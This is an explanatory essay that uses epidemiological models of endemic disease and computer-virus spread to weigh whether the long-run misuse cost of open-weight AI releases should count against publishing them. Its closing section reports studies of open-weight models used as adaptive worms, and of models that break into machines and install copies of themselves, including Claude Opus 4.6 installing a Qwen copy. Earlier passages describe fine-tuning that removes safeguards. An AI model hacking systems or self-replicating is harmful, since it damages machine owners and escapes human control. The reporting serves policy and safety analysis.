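# Should the long-run cost of misuse count in decisions to restrict open-weight AI models?

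## Open-weight models, endemic disease and the question of long-run cost

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A language model produces text by putting its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them during training, at great expense, until the outputs are good. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in a web server, is encoded in the weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

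"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish them because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run or retrain the model.

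### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Most people use a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date, through a company's service. The model runs on the company's computers, and the weights stay there. The company can therefore check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, close accounts, and correct or withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month from the public repository Hugging Face.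 If OpenAI stopped offering that model, it would become harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

Kimi K3 went from company-hosted access to open weights within weeks. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the unveiling because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, which would let other organisations host and modify the model. Running a model that large still takes a lot of hardware, owned or rented, but once the weights are out, access no longer depends on Moonshot's capacity or rules.

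Publishing a model's weights removes or weakens the developer's controls on its use. The developer cannot monitor requests that run on someone else's machine. Users can leave the filters switched off, because these are separate programs placed around the model. The licence still applies, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence terms forbade military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

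That leaves the safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse to write malicious software. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, can remove them. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful retraining, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites work that undid such protection with fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Well-meaning users can also disable safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose.

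One promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Several teams have sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, though a test of one version of the method on gpt-oss found it ineffective. It is also unclear how filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make the work onerous. Most safeguards so far have taken little work to remove.

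The same lack of central control makes open weights valuable. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on their phones. A company cannot take that model away from them or raise its price.

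By December 2026 open-weight models were just behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on an index of general capability on 3 December, about three months behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. Three months before that, Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on a different index and open ones the next four. Washington had by then debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

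### What "endemic" means

If nobody can withdraw a published model, any misuse it allows may continue indefinitely. Public health has long experience with such harms and a vocabulary for describing them.

*Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice, Third Edition*, a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines an epidemic as the occurrence of more cases of a disease than expected in a given place or group over a given period. A disease is endemic where it is constantly present, and the word can also refer to its usual level there. Health officials can therefore roughly predict next year's cases of an endemic disease, while an epidemic exceeds what they expect. Both definitions cover any "health condition", contagious or not.

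Immunity is resistance to an infection, which a person usually develops after catching it or being vaccinated. A group has herd immunity when enough of its members are immune that an infected person seldom meets anyone who can catch the disease. This gives some protection to the members who aren't immune.

Officials also grade how far they have pushed a disease back. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reports the scale that a 1997 workshop drew up:

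- Control means holding a disease down to a level that people locally accept, as with diarrhoeal diseases.
- Elimination means bringing it to zero within a defined area, as many countries have done with measles.
- Eradication means bringing infection to zero permanently and everywhere. Dowdle's example is smallpox.

The practical difference is cost. Under control or elimination, vaccination and monitoring have to continue because the disease would otherwise return, but after eradication they can stop.

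None of these terms describes how much damage a disease does, though in ordinary speech "endemic" has come to sound more reassuring than it should. The point came up often in early 2022, when several governments began to talk of living with COVID-19. Mendoza, Hartigan-Go and colleagues (2022), in *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means*, cite an article by Aris Katzourakis in *Nature* for the epidemiologist's definition, an infection whose overall rates are neither rising nor falling, and add that such an infection can still be deadly. Malaria killed an estimated 627,000 people in 2020. In the Democratic Republic of Congo alone, the national programme recorded 29,938 malaria deaths in 2025, according to Boechat (2026) in *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*. Tuberculosis made an estimated 10.6 million people ill in 2025 and killed 1.1 million, more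 than any other single infectious agent, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported by 王 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*. Michaelis and Wass, in *It does not matter whether COVID-19 is pandemic or endemic*, observe that endemic diseases often kill more people than epidemics do.

An endemic disease stays at a steady level as long as the conditions behind it are steady, and policy is one of those conditions. Mike Ryan, then head of the WHO's emergencies programme, told a panel in January 2022 that "endemic does not mean good", but he went too far in saying that it "just means it's here forever" (World Economic Forum, 2022). PATH's *Endemic is not the end* notes that malaria was once common in Washington, Rome and Shanghai. Public health measures drove it back mainly to the tropics and subtropics. Tuberculosis deaths have fallen by 35%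 since 2015.

### The question, and three ways to read it

For AI, the worry is that publishing a capable model adds harm and defence spending to every later year. The long-run misuse level is the yearly harm plus yearly defence spending once a capability has reached everyone who wants to misuse it. The sum includes defence spending because a society can suffer little harm and still spend heavily to keep it low, just as a country with few malaria deaths may be buying a great many bed nets. When a developer or a government decides whether to restrict the open release of a frontier model, should it count the long-run misuse level against release, and if so, how much of it?

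People who speak of "costing the endemic state" could mean any of three things.

Counting the long-run cost could mean estimating the total. For tuberculosis, that would be all 1.1 million deaths, all the illness, and all the money clinics spend on it. Such a figure helps a government decide how seriously to take a problem and how much to invest in defences. It would be hard to produce for open-weight models because, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers struggle to track where the models go and what people do with them. A total also includes harm that older models and ordinary tools would have allowed anyway, so it cannot alone count against any particular release.

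Counting the long-run cost could mean counting only the part that the decision changes, which is the difference between the cost with the release and the cost with the restriction. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse will settle at $10 billion a year whatever one developer does, and that the developer's release brings that state forward by a year. Misuse then costs $10 billion every year indefinitely, but the release adds only about $10 billion, once. If restriction would instead have held the level at $9 billion permanently, the release adds $1 billion every year. Health planners likewise credit a vaccination campaign only with the deaths it prevents. Dowdle similarly compares attempting eradication with continued control and with other uses of the same money, but concedes that economists have no settled way to value effects far in the future.

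Or they could mean treating the long-run level as unavoidable and leaving it out. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, comes close to this view on hacking. He expects criminals to use open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, and notes that hundreds of people are already hacked every day. He would still wait for a first disaster to move governments rather than push for a ban beforehand, because he thinks an early campaign would use up political goodwill and fail. That may be a good reason for activists to save their effort, but an official who already has to decide cannot use it to justify counting the damage as zero.

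In public health, this attitude is called endemic fatalism. BMJ's *Endemic Fatalism and Why It Won't Resolve COVID-19* criticizes the rush to reclassify the pandemic, and Mendoza and colleagues warn against using the word "endemic" as an excuse for doing nothing. Leaving the long-run cost out can still be correct. If someone else will release an equally capable model on the same day, the two futures are identical and the gap between them is zero. But anyone who relies on that zero has to have compared the two futures first.

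### The argument for counting it

The case for putting a cost on the long-run misuse level rests on five premises.

1. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Once people hold copies, no developer or government can call them all back.
2. Misuse of the released capability settles at a lasting level and does not fade to nothing.
3. That level is costly, whether in harm, in defence spending or in both.
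4. The decision to release or restrict changes the level, or changes the date at which society reaches it.
5. A decision should count every cost that it changes.

A decision about release should therefore count the change it makes to the long-run cost of misuse. This argument draws on two mostly separate literatures. Researchers on open-weight models often discuss irreversibility, and the idea that a harm can persist at a costly level comes from epidemiology. The rule about counting costs is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

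The conclusion covers only the difference between the two futures, so attributing the whole total to a single release requires a further argument. Because of the "or" in the fourth premise, a change in the date alone is enough to make the conclusion true. That change produces a cost of limited size, whereas a change in the level produces one that recurs every year. The rule about counting every cost applies to restriction as well as to release. If a government keeps a model from the public, the safety research that nobody does and the diagnosis that a farmer never gets are costs of that decision, and they may recur every year too.

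## What sets the level of an endemic disease and how its cost is counted

Most mathematical models of why some diseases persist, and at what level, are based on one that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. Its simplest form, the SIR model, divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease (S), people who are infected and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered and are immune (R).

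Let S, I and R stand for the share of the population in each group, so that the three add up to 1. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, write the model as three equations, each giving the speed at which one group grows or shrinks:

- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover per day. If an infection lasts ten days on average, γ is 0.1. The term βSI is the rate of new infections. It contains S because contact with an immune person produces no new case, and I because more infected people make more contacts.

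When a disease first arrives, nearly everyone is susceptible, so one infected person causes β new infections a day for 1/γ days, or β/γ in total. This total is the basic reproduction number, R0. If β is 0.3 and an infection lasts ten days, R0 is 3.

The number of infected people grows as long as new infections outnumber recoveries, which happens when βS is greater than γ. Dividing by β gives S greater than 1/R0. Growth therefore stops once the susceptible share falls to 1/R0, and the rest of the population, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold. The threshold is 67% for an R0 of 3 and about 94% for measles, which has an R0 of around 16.

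The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In real populations, sociable people tend to catch a disease early, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among the rest. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* (Crellen, Pi and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that this could lower the threshold from 60% to about 40% when R0 is 2.5.

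### Overshoot

Infections peak at the threshold but continue after it. With an R0 of 3, the model has 30% of the population infected at the peak. Each of them then infects fewer than one other person on average, but there are so many of them that the disease reaches another 27% of the population before it dies out. Epidemiologists call this extra share the overshoot.

The total comes from the first two equations. Dividing the second by the first removes time and leaves a relation between I and S, and integrating that relation shows that S + I − (ln S)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the start S is almost 1 and I is almost 0, so the value is 1. At the end I is 0 again. The share of people who never catch the disease, S∞, must therefore satisfy

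S∞ = e^(−R0(1 − S∞))

If R0 is 3, an unchecked epidemic infects about 94% of the population, even though it stops growing once 67% have been infected.

Suppose two cities of a million people face this disease, and that recovery gives permanent immunity. The first does nothing, and 940,000 people fall ill. The second slows the spread for long enough that few people are infected when it reaches the herd immunity threshold, so its epidemic ends after slightly more than 667,000 infections. Both cities end up with herd immunity and no disease, but the first has had about 270,000 more infections. If the disease kills one in 200 of those who catch it, an invented figure, that is more than 1,300 extra deaths. Comparing only the end states would leave out these deaths, which depend on how each city got there.

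Nguyen and colleagues proved that the overshoot in this model can never exceed 29.8% of the population, which it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. A more contagious disease infects so many people before the peak that fewer are left to infect afterwards. They compared the prediction with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that did little to slow the virus. With R0 at about 2.3, the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, and antibody surveys suggest 30%. But the model greatly overestimated the total number of infections, because it predicted that 57% of people would have been infected by the peak, whereas the surveys put the figure at 36%. The surveys do show that almost half of the infections in that wave came after the peak.

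### How fading immunity keeps a disease going

In the SIR model, the disease always disappears eventually, because recovered people stay immune and nobody new arrives. A disease becomes endemic when there is a continuing supply of susceptible people, for example from births or from waning immunity, the loss of protection over time.

El Khalifi and Britton (2023), in *Extending susceptible-infectious-recovered-susceptible epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity*, start from the standard way of adding waning to the model. A share ω of the recovered people loses all immunity each day and returns to the susceptible group, so the first equation gains a term ωR and the third loses it. If immunity lasts a year on average, ω is 1/365. Leaving out births and deaths, the steady level follows in three steps from the requirement that no group grows or shrinks:

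1. Infections hold steady only if βS = γ, so S = 1/R0.
2. Recoveries must balance losses of immunity, so γI = ωR, which gives R = (γ/ω)I.
3. The shares add up to 1, so I + (γ/ω)I = 1 − 1/R0.

Solving for I gives the endemic level:

I* = [ω/(γ + ω)](1 − 1/R0)

Crellen and colleagues use a shorter version, (ω/γ)(1 − 1/R0), which is almost identical when immunity lasts much longer than the infection.

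The table shows the formula's results for a disease with an R0 of 3 and a ten-day infection in a population of one million. The last row assumes a life expectancy of 80 years and lifelong immunity, so babies are the only new susceptible people.

| Average immunity | Infected at any time | New infections per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8% (about 17,800 people) | about 650,000 |
| Ten years | 0.18% (about 1,800 people) | about 66,000 |
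| Lifelong | 0.023% (about 230 people) | about 8,300 |

The germ is equally contagious in every row, but it causes nearly eighty times as many infections a year in the first row as in the last. R0 has much less effect once it is well above 1. Doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the endemic level by only a quarter, because most people who lose their immunity soon catch the disease again in either case. R0 matters a great deal near 1. Lowering it from 3 to 1.5 halves the endemic level, and lowering it to 1 brings the level to zero. Cleaner water, better ventilation or mosquito nets can do that for some diseases.

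At the endemic level, the susceptible share is exactly 1/R0, so the population is at the herd immunity threshold. The disease persists there because each case causes, on average, one new case. To eliminate the disease, a society has to keep the susceptible share below 1/R0, which takes continual vaccination when immunity wanes.

Immunity usually fades gradually, but the formula assumes that people lose it all at once. El Khalifi and Britton calculated the difference this makes, using figures similar to those for the Delta variant of COVID-19: an R0 of 5, a seven-day infection and an average of one year's worth of full immunity. The formula gives about 1.5% of people infected at any time. With a linear decline in immunity it is 3%, and with an exponential decline, which they consider more realistic, it is 4.9%. The level is higher with gradual fading because people whose protection has only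 partly faded can already catch the virus and pass it on.

They also calculated how much vaccine it would take to keep the disease at zero. A population of 10 million would need 8.1 million doses a year in the one-step model, 12.5 million in the straight-line model and 21.4 million, or more than two per person, in the exponential model. These figures assume that a vaccine initially gives full protection and that the authorities know whose immunity has dropped.

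A disease can take a long time to settle at a steady level. *Modelling immunity gaps to quantify infection resurgences* compares immunity that halves in about 70 days with immunity that halves in about two years. Infections soon reached a steady level when immunity faded quickly, but when it faded slowly they rose and fell in waves for much longer and ended up lower. An official could easily mistake a trough between waves for the long-run level.

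### How health economists cost a long-run state

Health economists usually estimate how much a vaccine or other measure changes the cost of a disease, not the disease's total cost. Their main choice is how to model the infection.

A static model gives every susceptible person a fixed risk of infection, whatever happens to anyone else. In a dynamic model, the risk depends on how many people are infected at the time, as in the SIR equations. *Economic Evaluation of Vaccination Programs* (Brisson and Edmunds, 2003) compared the two methods for chickenpox. Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, because they meet fewer infected people, and a static model leaves this out. Most economic evaluations of vaccines still used static models at the time of the paper.

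Static and dynamic models can differ greatly in how many cases they predict a vaccine will prevent. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3, a vaccine gives lifelong immunity, and clinics vaccinate half of all newborns. A static model predicts half as many cases. In the dynamic model, the long-run number of cases is proportional to 1 − p − 1/R0, where p is the vaccinated share. This value falls from 0.67 to 0.17, so cases fall by three quarters. If clinics vaccinate 67% of newborns, the dynamic model predicts that the disease disappears, while the static model still predicts a third of the original cases. At 50% coverage, an unvaccinated person's yearly risk of infection also falls by three quarters. People who catch the disease therefore tend to catch it later in life, when some diseases are more dangerous.

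*Beyond efficacy* (Edmunds, 2015) sets out the usual procedure. The modeller fits a transmission model to data from before vaccination, assumes a level of coverage, and runs the model with and without the vaccination programme to see how its effect changes from year to year. The modeller then adds the cost of a case, the cost of vaccination, and the health lost in each case. Economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year of illness counts for less.

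The *WHO guide on the economic evaluation of influenza vaccination* accepts static models where the people vaccinated are unlikely to affect transmission much. Such models can cover a single flu season and still count the years of life lost to a death in that season, by assigning one sum to the death. But *Comparison of static and dynamic models of maternal immunization*, a study of whooping cough in Brazil, found that a static model can mislead even when the measure reaches only a small group, if large-scale vaccination is going on alongside it.

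A dynamic model produces a different number of cases for every future year, so the analyst has to decide how many years to count, a period called the time horizon. Analysts also discount, giving later years less weight than earlier ones. Either choice can reverse the verdict on a programme that does harm early and good late, or the other way round. For about fourteen years, British officials believed they faced such a case with chickenpox.

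### Chickenpox in the United Kingdom

Nearly everyone in Britain used to catch chickenpox as a child. About half of children have had it by the age of four and 90% by ten. It is usually mild, though it can cause bacterial infections, inflammation of the brain and strokes. The virus then stays dormant in the body and can return decades later as shingles, a painful rash that is worse in older people.

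In 2009 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the UK government, decided against routine chickenpox vaccination for children. The main reason was concern about shingles (JCVI, 2023). On one hypothesis, adults who have had chickenpox get an immune boost whenever they meet an infected child, which keeps the dormant virus in check. If vaccination removed chickenpox from circulation, middle-aged adults would lose these boosts and more of them would get shingles. The committee's modellers assumed that one boost could protect for as long as 20 years.

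On that assumption, the programme looked poor value over 30 to 50 years and could become cost-effective only after 80 to 100. The model counted a benefit from the endemic disease as well as its harm, and the predicted loss of that benefit offset most of the programme's gain within any period a government was likely to plan for. The committee instead recommended a shingles vaccine for people in their seventies, and said it would reconsider when there was better evidence.

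The evidence came largely from the United States, which had vaccinated children against chickenpox since 1995. Shingles was already increasing there before the programme, and it kept increasing at the same rate afterwards, then levelled off. If the boosting effect had been as strong as the British model assumed, the increase should have sped up. Nobody has established why shingles was increasing in the first place, which makes it hard to rule out a small effect, and JCVI did not do so. Its modellers fitted a new version of the model to the American data and cut the duration of a boost from 20 years to about three, testing one year and five years as alternatives.

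The earlier model had also predicted that chickenpox would rebound after an initial fall. The new one did not, and countries that already vaccinated had seen no rebound. A University of Bristol study measured the effects of chickenpox more fully, including mild cases that no doctor sees and the days that parents take off work. It also found that official records missed many hospital admissions because staff recorded the complication but not the chickenpox that caused it.

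With these changes, vaccination was cost-effective, and it might save money if the vaccine was cheap enough. In November 2023 JCVI recommended two doses, at 12 and 18 months. According to East Sussex County Council's *Chickenpox vaccine added to routine childhood immunisations from January 2026*, the programme began on 1 January 2026, with a catch-up dose from November for children born between January 2020 and August 2022. The catch-up matters because a child who missed both the vaccine and the disease could grow up susceptible, and chickenpox is more serious in adults. Lockdowns had left more such children than usual.

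The committee's 2009 method was reasonable. It used a dynamic model, covered the following century and included a side effect that a cruder analysis would have missed. But much of the result depended on one number that nobody had measured well, and the resulting mistake harmed the children who caught chickenpox in the meantime.

### Rubella in Greece

In Greece, vaccination against rubella increased serious illness, a danger British officials had feared with a different disease. Rubella is mild in children, but if a woman catches it in the first months of pregnancy, it can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or lasting damage to the baby, known as congenital rubella syndrome. The long-run harm from rubella therefore depends mostly on how many pregnant women catch it.

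*Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reports that doctors in Greece began giving one-year-olds a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in about 1975. The government had no plan to reach high coverage or to protect adolescents and young women, and coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. Earlier modelling had suggested that vaccinating infants could increase congenital rubella in the long run if coverage was below 50% to 60%.

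That level of coverage slowed the virus but was too low to stop it. Girls who had neither the vaccine nor the disease in childhood reached childbearing age without immunity. In studies of pregnant women in Athens, the share without immunity rose from 11% in 1980 to 36% in 1990–91.

A major rubella epidemic followed in Greece in 1993. Patients at the health services studied were 17 years old on average, whereas a study from the early 1960s had put the average age of infection at 8.5. Doctors reported fewer cases overall than in the 1983 epidemic, the largest on record, but a higher rate among people aged 15 and over. Investigators confirmed 25 babies with congenital rubella, about 25 for every 100,000 births, and at least seven of them died. This was probably the country's largest outbreak of congenital rubella since 1950.

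This explanation is only probable because Greece had no system for tracking congenital rubella, before or after the vaccine arrived. Hospitals may have missed many affected babies in earlier decades, and the 25 counted in 1993 were only the severe cases. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think an earlier outbreak of that size would probably have been mentioned in medical journals or official records. Independent evidence on vaccine coverage, patients' ages and immunity in pregnant women also fits their explanation.

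An economist who measured the cost of rubella by the number of cases would have wrongly concluded that 1993 was a better year than 1983. A forecast from a static model would have been wrong in a similar way, because such a model cannot represent infections moving from children to young adults.

### The 2020 dispute over COVID-19

In the autumn of 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had completed a large trial, scientists argued publicly about how much the long-run state of the disease should influence policy in the meantime. The *Great Barrington Declaration* (Kulldorff, 2020), signed on 4 October by Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya, said that every population would eventually reach widespread immunity, with or without a vaccine, and that policy should aim to get there with as little harm as possible. It proposed a policy called focused protection, in which young people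 at low risk would return to normal life and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the old and the sick until the virus was less of a threat to them.

They also argued that lockdowns themselves caused harm. The BMJ reported their concerns about suicides, domestic violence and missed childhood vaccinations, and Gupta's warning about hunger in poor countries. Kulldorff said that herd immunity was "a biological reality" rather than a strategy, and that reaching it sooner would shorten the lockdowns.

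The John Snow Memorandum, which researchers published in *The Lancet* later that month, disputed the end point. They wrote that there was no evidence that infection gave lasting protection. If immunity waned, the disease would become endemic, causing repeated epidemics and leaving vulnerable people at risk indefinitely. They wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived. They also doubted that anyone could isolate the vulnerable, who made up as much as 30% of the population in some places. PolitiFact's *Great Barrington herd immunity document widely disputed by scientists* reports that many health officials and scientists agreed, calling the plan unethical and nearly impossible.

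Part of the disagreement was about what herd immunity means. The Declaration defined it as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. In the waning model, this is the endemic level, which can be very low or very high. If immunity lasts one year and R0 is 3, there are 65 infections for every 100 people each year, so the vulnerable cannot safely come out of isolation.

Isolation also left little or no margin for reaching herd immunity. If 30% of the population stays shielded and susceptible, at most 70% can become immune. That is just above the simple threshold for an R0 of 3, but Crellen and colleagues put R0 in Britain at 4, which raises the threshold to 75%. Uneven mixing might have lowered the threshold. Ordinary precautions would lower it too, which is why the Declaration recommended hand washing and staying at home when ill, but it rises again when people stop taking them.

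Nobody knew in October 2020 how long immunity to Covid-19 lasted. Doctors in Hong Kong had reported the first confirmed reinfection in August, in a man who had first tested positive 142 days earlier. A handful of such cases could not establish how long immunity lasted on average. Immunity to the coronaviruses that cause colds seemed to last less than a year. Crellen and colleagues had modelled several possibilities for the British government earlier that year. In their worst case, immunity lasted three months after a mild infection and a year after a severe one, and the winter peak was three times as high as with permanent immunity. They warned that pursuing herd immunity might lead to repeated waves.

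Vaccination began in Britain on 8 December 2020, nine weeks after the Declaration, which greatly weakened the case for letting infections happen sooner. The Declaration had acknowledged that a vaccine could help, but its plan gave no value to waiting for one. People who avoided the virus until after vaccination were much less likely to die of it, so the timing of infection mattered a great deal even if everyone was going to catch it eventually. The Memorandum's advice to hold out depended on vaccines arriving soon.

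New variants then undermined both sides' hopes that the epidemic would end. About two thirds of Manaus residents had caught the virus by the end of the first wave, yet the city had a second severe wave in January 2021 as the Gamma variant spread. Delta, with an R0 of about 5, raised the simple threshold to 80%. Omicron, which appeared late in 2021, infected many people who had already had the disease, the vaccine or both. Immunity from either source weakened against infection within months but held up much better against severe illness.

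The Memorandum was therefore right that infection would not bring lasting herd immunity and that there would be repeated waves. Vaccination did not bring lasting herd immunity either. COVID-19 became endemic both in countries that had suppressed it and in those that had not, so the Declaration was broadly right that populations would end up in a similar place. But it was wrong to treat this as a reason to get there quickly. How much harm the lockdowns did is a separate question, but vaccines greatly shortened the time for which anyone needed to consider a lockdown.

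## What would count as infection and immunity in AI misuse

The disease equations work for measles and COVID-19 because the same person catches the infection, suffers from it, passes it on and becomes immune, at least for a while. In AI misuse, different people usually fill these roles, and some roles go unfilled.

People who compare misuse to an endemic disease may mean any of three processes. Copying is the spread of a model's weights among users. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine, installs itself there and uses it to attack others. In a direct attack, one person sends fraud, extortion or malicious software to many targets, who don't pass it on. The table gives the nearest counterpart of each part of the disease model.

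| Disease model | Copying | Worm | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | The file of weights | The worm program | The attacker's method |
| Host | Anyone who wants the model | A vulnerable machine | A person or organisation |
| Contact | A download | A network connection | A message or a break-in attempt |
| Infection | Having a copy | Running the worm and spreading it | Losing money or data |
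| Recovery | Deleting the copy | Cleaning the machine | Repairing the damage |
| Immunity | None | A patch that closes the flaw | A defence already in place |

Worms fit the disease model best. Most fraud and extortion is direct attack, though, and needs a different model.

### Copying the weights

In SIR terms, people without a copy of the weights are susceptible and people with one are infected. Deleting the file doesn't really count as recovery, because the person can download it again. With a recovery rate of zero, R0 has no upper limit and the herd immunity threshold rises to 100%. The SIR model then predicts only that everyone who wants a copy will end up with one.

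Even the infection term is wrong. People mostly download weights from a public repository, so the next person's chance of getting them hardly depends on how many others already have them. The term also wrongly treats having a copy as being infected. The farmer with a cassava model on her phone would count as infected, although she harms nobody and nobody has harmed her.

The same equations can describe some other things in AI quite well. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) applies them to AI-written text that gets into training data. Collections of text infect the models that train on them, the models infect the collections by producing more text, and filtering counts as recovery. The paper's middle scenario has an R0 of 2.62, which is an illustration and not a measurement. The equations suit that problem because contaminated text leads to more contaminated text, whereas people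 deceived by a forged invoice do not start forging invoices as a result.

### Computer viruses

Computer viruses do pass from victim to victim. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemiological models to them using a random network of one-way links, according to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network research.

In the IBM models, the virus's birth rate is the chance each day that an infected machine infects another, and its death rate is the chance each day that someone finds and removes the virus from an infected machine. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, explain that a cleaned machine can immediately catch the virus again. This is the waning-immunity model with the duration of immunity set to zero. In its simplest form, where every machine is equally likely to infect every other, the endemic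 level is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the birth rate divided by the death rate. A virus whose birth rate is five times its death rate should settle on 80% of machines. If the death rate is higher than the birth rate, the virus dies out.

Real viruses stayed far below 80%. IBM recorded incidents among several hundred thousand office PCs for six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses appeared in these records, and ten viruses caused two thirds of the latest year's incidents. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, Kephart and White (1993) proposed several reasons why viruses had not spread further. Many were below the threshold. People exchanged software mostly within small circles, which slowed the spread. In well-run companies, staff who found one infected machine also checked its neighbours. Kephart and White called this practice a "kill signal" and suggested building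 it into networks.

The viruses that survived were a puzzle because they stayed rare but lasted a long time. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. After a sharp early drop, the survivors had typical lifetimes of six to fourteen months, depending on the type, although antivirus software could usually remove them within days or weeks of the first report. Viruses that became endemic typically infected at most one computer in 1,000. The simple formula gives that figure only if R0 is about 1.001, and it is hard to believe that every surviving virus happened to have an R0 so close to 1.

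Their explanation was that most machines in a computer network have a few links and a small number have very many. These hubs catch a virus early and pass it to many others. The threshold for the spreading rate along each link is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links, so a few hubs can greatly lower it. In an invented example, 99% of machines have five links and 1% have 500. The average is about ten links, but the average square is about 2,500, so the threshold is 0.004. If every machine had ten links, it would be 0.1. In a network that keeps growing, with ever larger hubs, the threshold approaches zero and even a virus that spreads very weakly can persist.

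The virus persists at a very low level, however. In the simulated network, where each machine has at least three links and the average is six, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. At a λ of 0.044, about one machine in 1,000 is infected. In a network with the same average but evenly distributed links, any virus with a λ below 0.167 would disappear.

When connections are uneven, it also matters which machines are protected. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, protecting machines at random hardly worked because it missed too many hubs. Protecting about 16% of machines, starting with the best connected, was enough to eliminate a virus with a λ of 0.25. Real networks are finite, so they keep some threshold, but in a realistic case the review puts it at about a tenth of the value for an evenly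 connected network.

White and colleagues found that antivirus software worked well within an organisation but did not explain the main changes worldwide, where changes in computers mattered more. The Brain virus, one of the first on PCs, spread when people started their machines from a floppy disk and then used other disks. Once PCs started from hard disks, Brain had few chances to spread, and after 1990 IBM saw it only once in its sample.

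### Worms that run on open-weight models

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by closing the flaws it uses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen trials, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended.

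In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and install a working copy of an open-weight model, which could then attack the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of a Qwen model instead, and succeeded in 81% of attempts.

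At a success rate of 33%, a copy that tries four vulnerable machines before anyone removes it will produce 1.3 new copies on average, so R0 is above 1. But the researchers chose vulnerable machines to attack, and nobody knows how many a worm would find on a typical network. Patching, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing networks into sections all still work against the worm. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reported that outside experts disagreed about how alarming the worm was. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic had named AI worms as a new threat by October.

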